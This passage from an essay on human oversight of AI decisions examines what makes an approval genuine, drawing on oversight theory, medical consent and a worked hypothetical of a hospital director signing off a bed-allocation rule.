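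The director can game this test too, by keeping notes or asking an AI system which cases are equivalent. Notes seem harmless, since a person who works out that two cases are equivalent has understood them. The AI's help would spoil the test, because the test would then measure the AI's consistency instead of hers. The test can show that the director has a view and that the rule matches it, which is what a reader of the log needs to know about an endorsement, but it can't show that her view is fair, since a cruel person can also be consistent.

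### Four conditions, and how to test them

Sterz and colleagues combine most of these conditions in a theory of effective oversight. An overseer needs causal power, meaning she can change something relevant, and epistemic access, meaning she knows enough to see a risk and what would reduce it. She also needs self-control, which she may lose if she is exhausted or the work is too dull for anyone to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues also use the first three as their conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarise the theory as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

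Requiring causal power rules out pseudo-options, and epistemic access corresponds to understanding. Time contributes to both knowledge and self-control, but it isn't a separate condition. This fits Sterz and colleagues' view that an overseer who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex has made a real decision.

The legal tests in the table do not require the overseer to have fitting intentions. Suppose, for example, that a racist oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has authority, knowledge and self-control, and his log would show the many overrides that a regulator hopes to see, but he bases them on the applicants' race, which is the wrong reason to override.

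The condition that an overseer must want to reduce risk doesn't suit every approval. Sterz and colleagues require it because they define effective oversight by its main goal, which is reducing risk. A user who approves the deletion of her own photographs has no such duty, and her approval authorizes the deletion even if she gives it out of spite towards the relatives in them.

Testing the four conditions is a separate problem. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests of how well the oversight works, which take more resources and depend on the context. A checklist can confirm that a hospital has an override button and has trained its staff, while an empirical test would measure how often staff override the system when it is wrong. Langer,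 Lazar and Baum also ask when an organisation should repeat its tests. A change of model is an obvious reason to do so.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways for overseers to do this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. The weak approver in the table detects some errors, but she refuses about 22 good proposals for each bad one she stops, so whether she reduces harm overall depends on how much harm those refusals cause.

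This standard suits an approval meant to prevent harm, but it can't be the only test. A patient's consent to an operation matters even if the surgeon would have chosen just as well without her, because it is her body.

### How much is enough

Some conditions are all-or-nothing, such as whether the approver knew that she was approving something and whether refusing could have had any effect. If refusing could have had no effect, reading the proposal more carefully won't make up for it. Understanding, attention and the burden of refusing come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues accept that overseers need only be effective enough for their context, but they leave open how effective that is.

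The share of bad proposals an approver must catch depends partly on what is at stake. Suppose an employer wants no more than one approved proposal in 1,000 to be bad. If 1 percent of the system's proposals are bad, and the approver refuses 3 percent of the good ones, she must refuse about 90 percent of the bad ones. If 5 percent are bad, she must refuse about 98 percent of them. An employer that can tolerate one bad proposal in 100, perhaps because anyone can undo the damage in a minute, needs no approver when only 1 percent of proposals are bad.

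Medical ethics has a similar idea. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend a sliding scale, on which a patient needs more decision-making ability to make a riskier choice. Critics object that a patient could then be competent to accept a safe treatment but not to refuse it, although both answers seem to require understanding the same facts. These critics suggest that riskier choices require stronger *evidence* of competence, not more competence.

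Both versions apply to approvals. A user needs more understanding to approve the permanent deletion of her archive than to empty a download folder, because she has more to take into account. The agent should also have better evidence that she understood, so it might ask her to type the archive's name. The asymmetry that troubles the critics is often desirable here, because stopping a deletion usually does less harm than allowing it. The same isn't true of the bed rule, because refusing it leaves another rule in place and somebody will still go without a bed.

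### Would most medical consent fail too?

One could object that if approving an AI decision requires a catch rate, a teach-back and 20 reworded cases, then perhaps nobody has ever validly consented to anything. Patients often sign forms they barely understand, yet nobody concludes that their surgeons committed assault. *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (Tam et al., 2015) pooled 103 studies and found that about three quarters of participants knew they could withdraw, but only about half understood randomisation.

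A patient can consent without meeting all the strict standards. She is using a power over her own body, and on Millum and Bromwich's view she needs to understand very little to do so. A file-deleting agent should require similarly little understanding from its user. The hospital director's signature, by contrast, is worth something to the patients only if she did the work it certifies. Similarly, a surgeon has to understand the operation, even though her patient doesn't.

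Cancelling every imperfect medical consent would leave sick people untreated, but when a reviewer's sign-off turns out to be nominal, the organisation can usually have someone review the decision properly or admit that software made it. Medicine also has safeguards besides the patient's signature, such as the doctor's training and duty of care, while companies often present human approval as the main safeguard against an AI system's mistakes. An approval has to meet a higher standard when more depends on it.

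Part of the objection still stands, because some medical consent probably is nominal. But a singing teacher who thought she was booking a scan has not consented to radiotherapy, even though hospitals collect many such signatures. Improving medical consent would be better than lowering the standard for AI approvals to match.

### The bed rule, signed twice

In a hypothetical case, the director receives the vendor's ninety-page report half an hour before a meeting. The approval screen shows one rule, a predicted fall in deaths and two buttons, "approve" and "request changes". She has heard that requesting changes would mean explaining the delay to the board. But the rule would start anyway, because the IT department has scheduled it for eight o'clock and nobody has told the department to wait for her. She reads the summary, thinks that counting waiting time sounds fair, and signs after three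 minutes, and her decision is logged as "reviewed and approved".

Her sign-off is nominal for all three jobs. She hasn't certified the survival estimates, since neither she nor anyone she relied on checked them. She likes the idea of counting waiting time but couldn't say how much it counts or what happens to a patient who transfers from another hospital, so she hasn't endorsed this rule over any other. She also hasn't authorized it in any way that matters, because the rule would have started without her. The people who set the schedule are responsible for the rule, while she is responsible for saying she reviewed it.

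Now suppose the hospital starts six weeks earlier. Its board, which has the legal power to set the policy, asks a panel of patients, staff and local residents to compare several rules, including a lottery among patients with similar chances. The panel publishes its reasons for counting each day of waiting as two percentage points of survival, and the board adopts that weight, subject to the director's approval. Before she sees the figure, the director writes down her own, three percentage points.

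She then tries the draft on invented patients. The first has a 90 percent chance of surviving with a bed and 85 percent without, while the second has 60 percent with a bed and 10 percent without. They have waited equally long, and the draft gives the bed to the first patient, though it would help the second ten times as much. She could not have learned this from the summary. She refuses to sign, and the developers have to respond because the hospital will keep its existing practice until she does. With the board's agreement, they change the rule to count how much a bed improves each patient's chances.

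The director also tests the weight given to waiting time. One patient has waited one day, and a bed would improve his chances by 40 points. Another has waited five days, and a bed would improve her chances by 34 points. At two points a day, the second patient gets the bed by 44 to 42. At one point a day, the first gets it by 41 to 39. The director can now see whom the weight helps and whom it harms. She still leans towards three points a day, but she accepts the panel's argument that a higher weight would lead to too many deaths.

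A statistician certifies that the software follows the rule and that its estimates match the hospital's records, but warns that the estimates for patients without a bed are less certain, because the records never show how the same patient would have fared both with and without one. The director answers most of the reworded cases consistently. When someone asks about the transferred patient, she says his four days in the other queue should count, since he was just as ill there, and has the developers correct that too.

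Her final signature takes 30 seconds. It is a genuine endorsement because she judged the rule for reasons she accepts and would have refused a worse one. It is also an authorization because her office gives her the power to bring the board's policy into force, and the rule could not start without her. Her signature does not certify the model, and the log names the statistician as responsible for that.

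The director's signature doesn't cover the nightly lists either. A doctor reviews each patient's ranking and can change it before anyone loses a bed. If the vendor replaces the survival model, the statistician has to check the new one, but the director's endorsement of the weight can stand until someone changes the weight or gives her a reason to doubt it.
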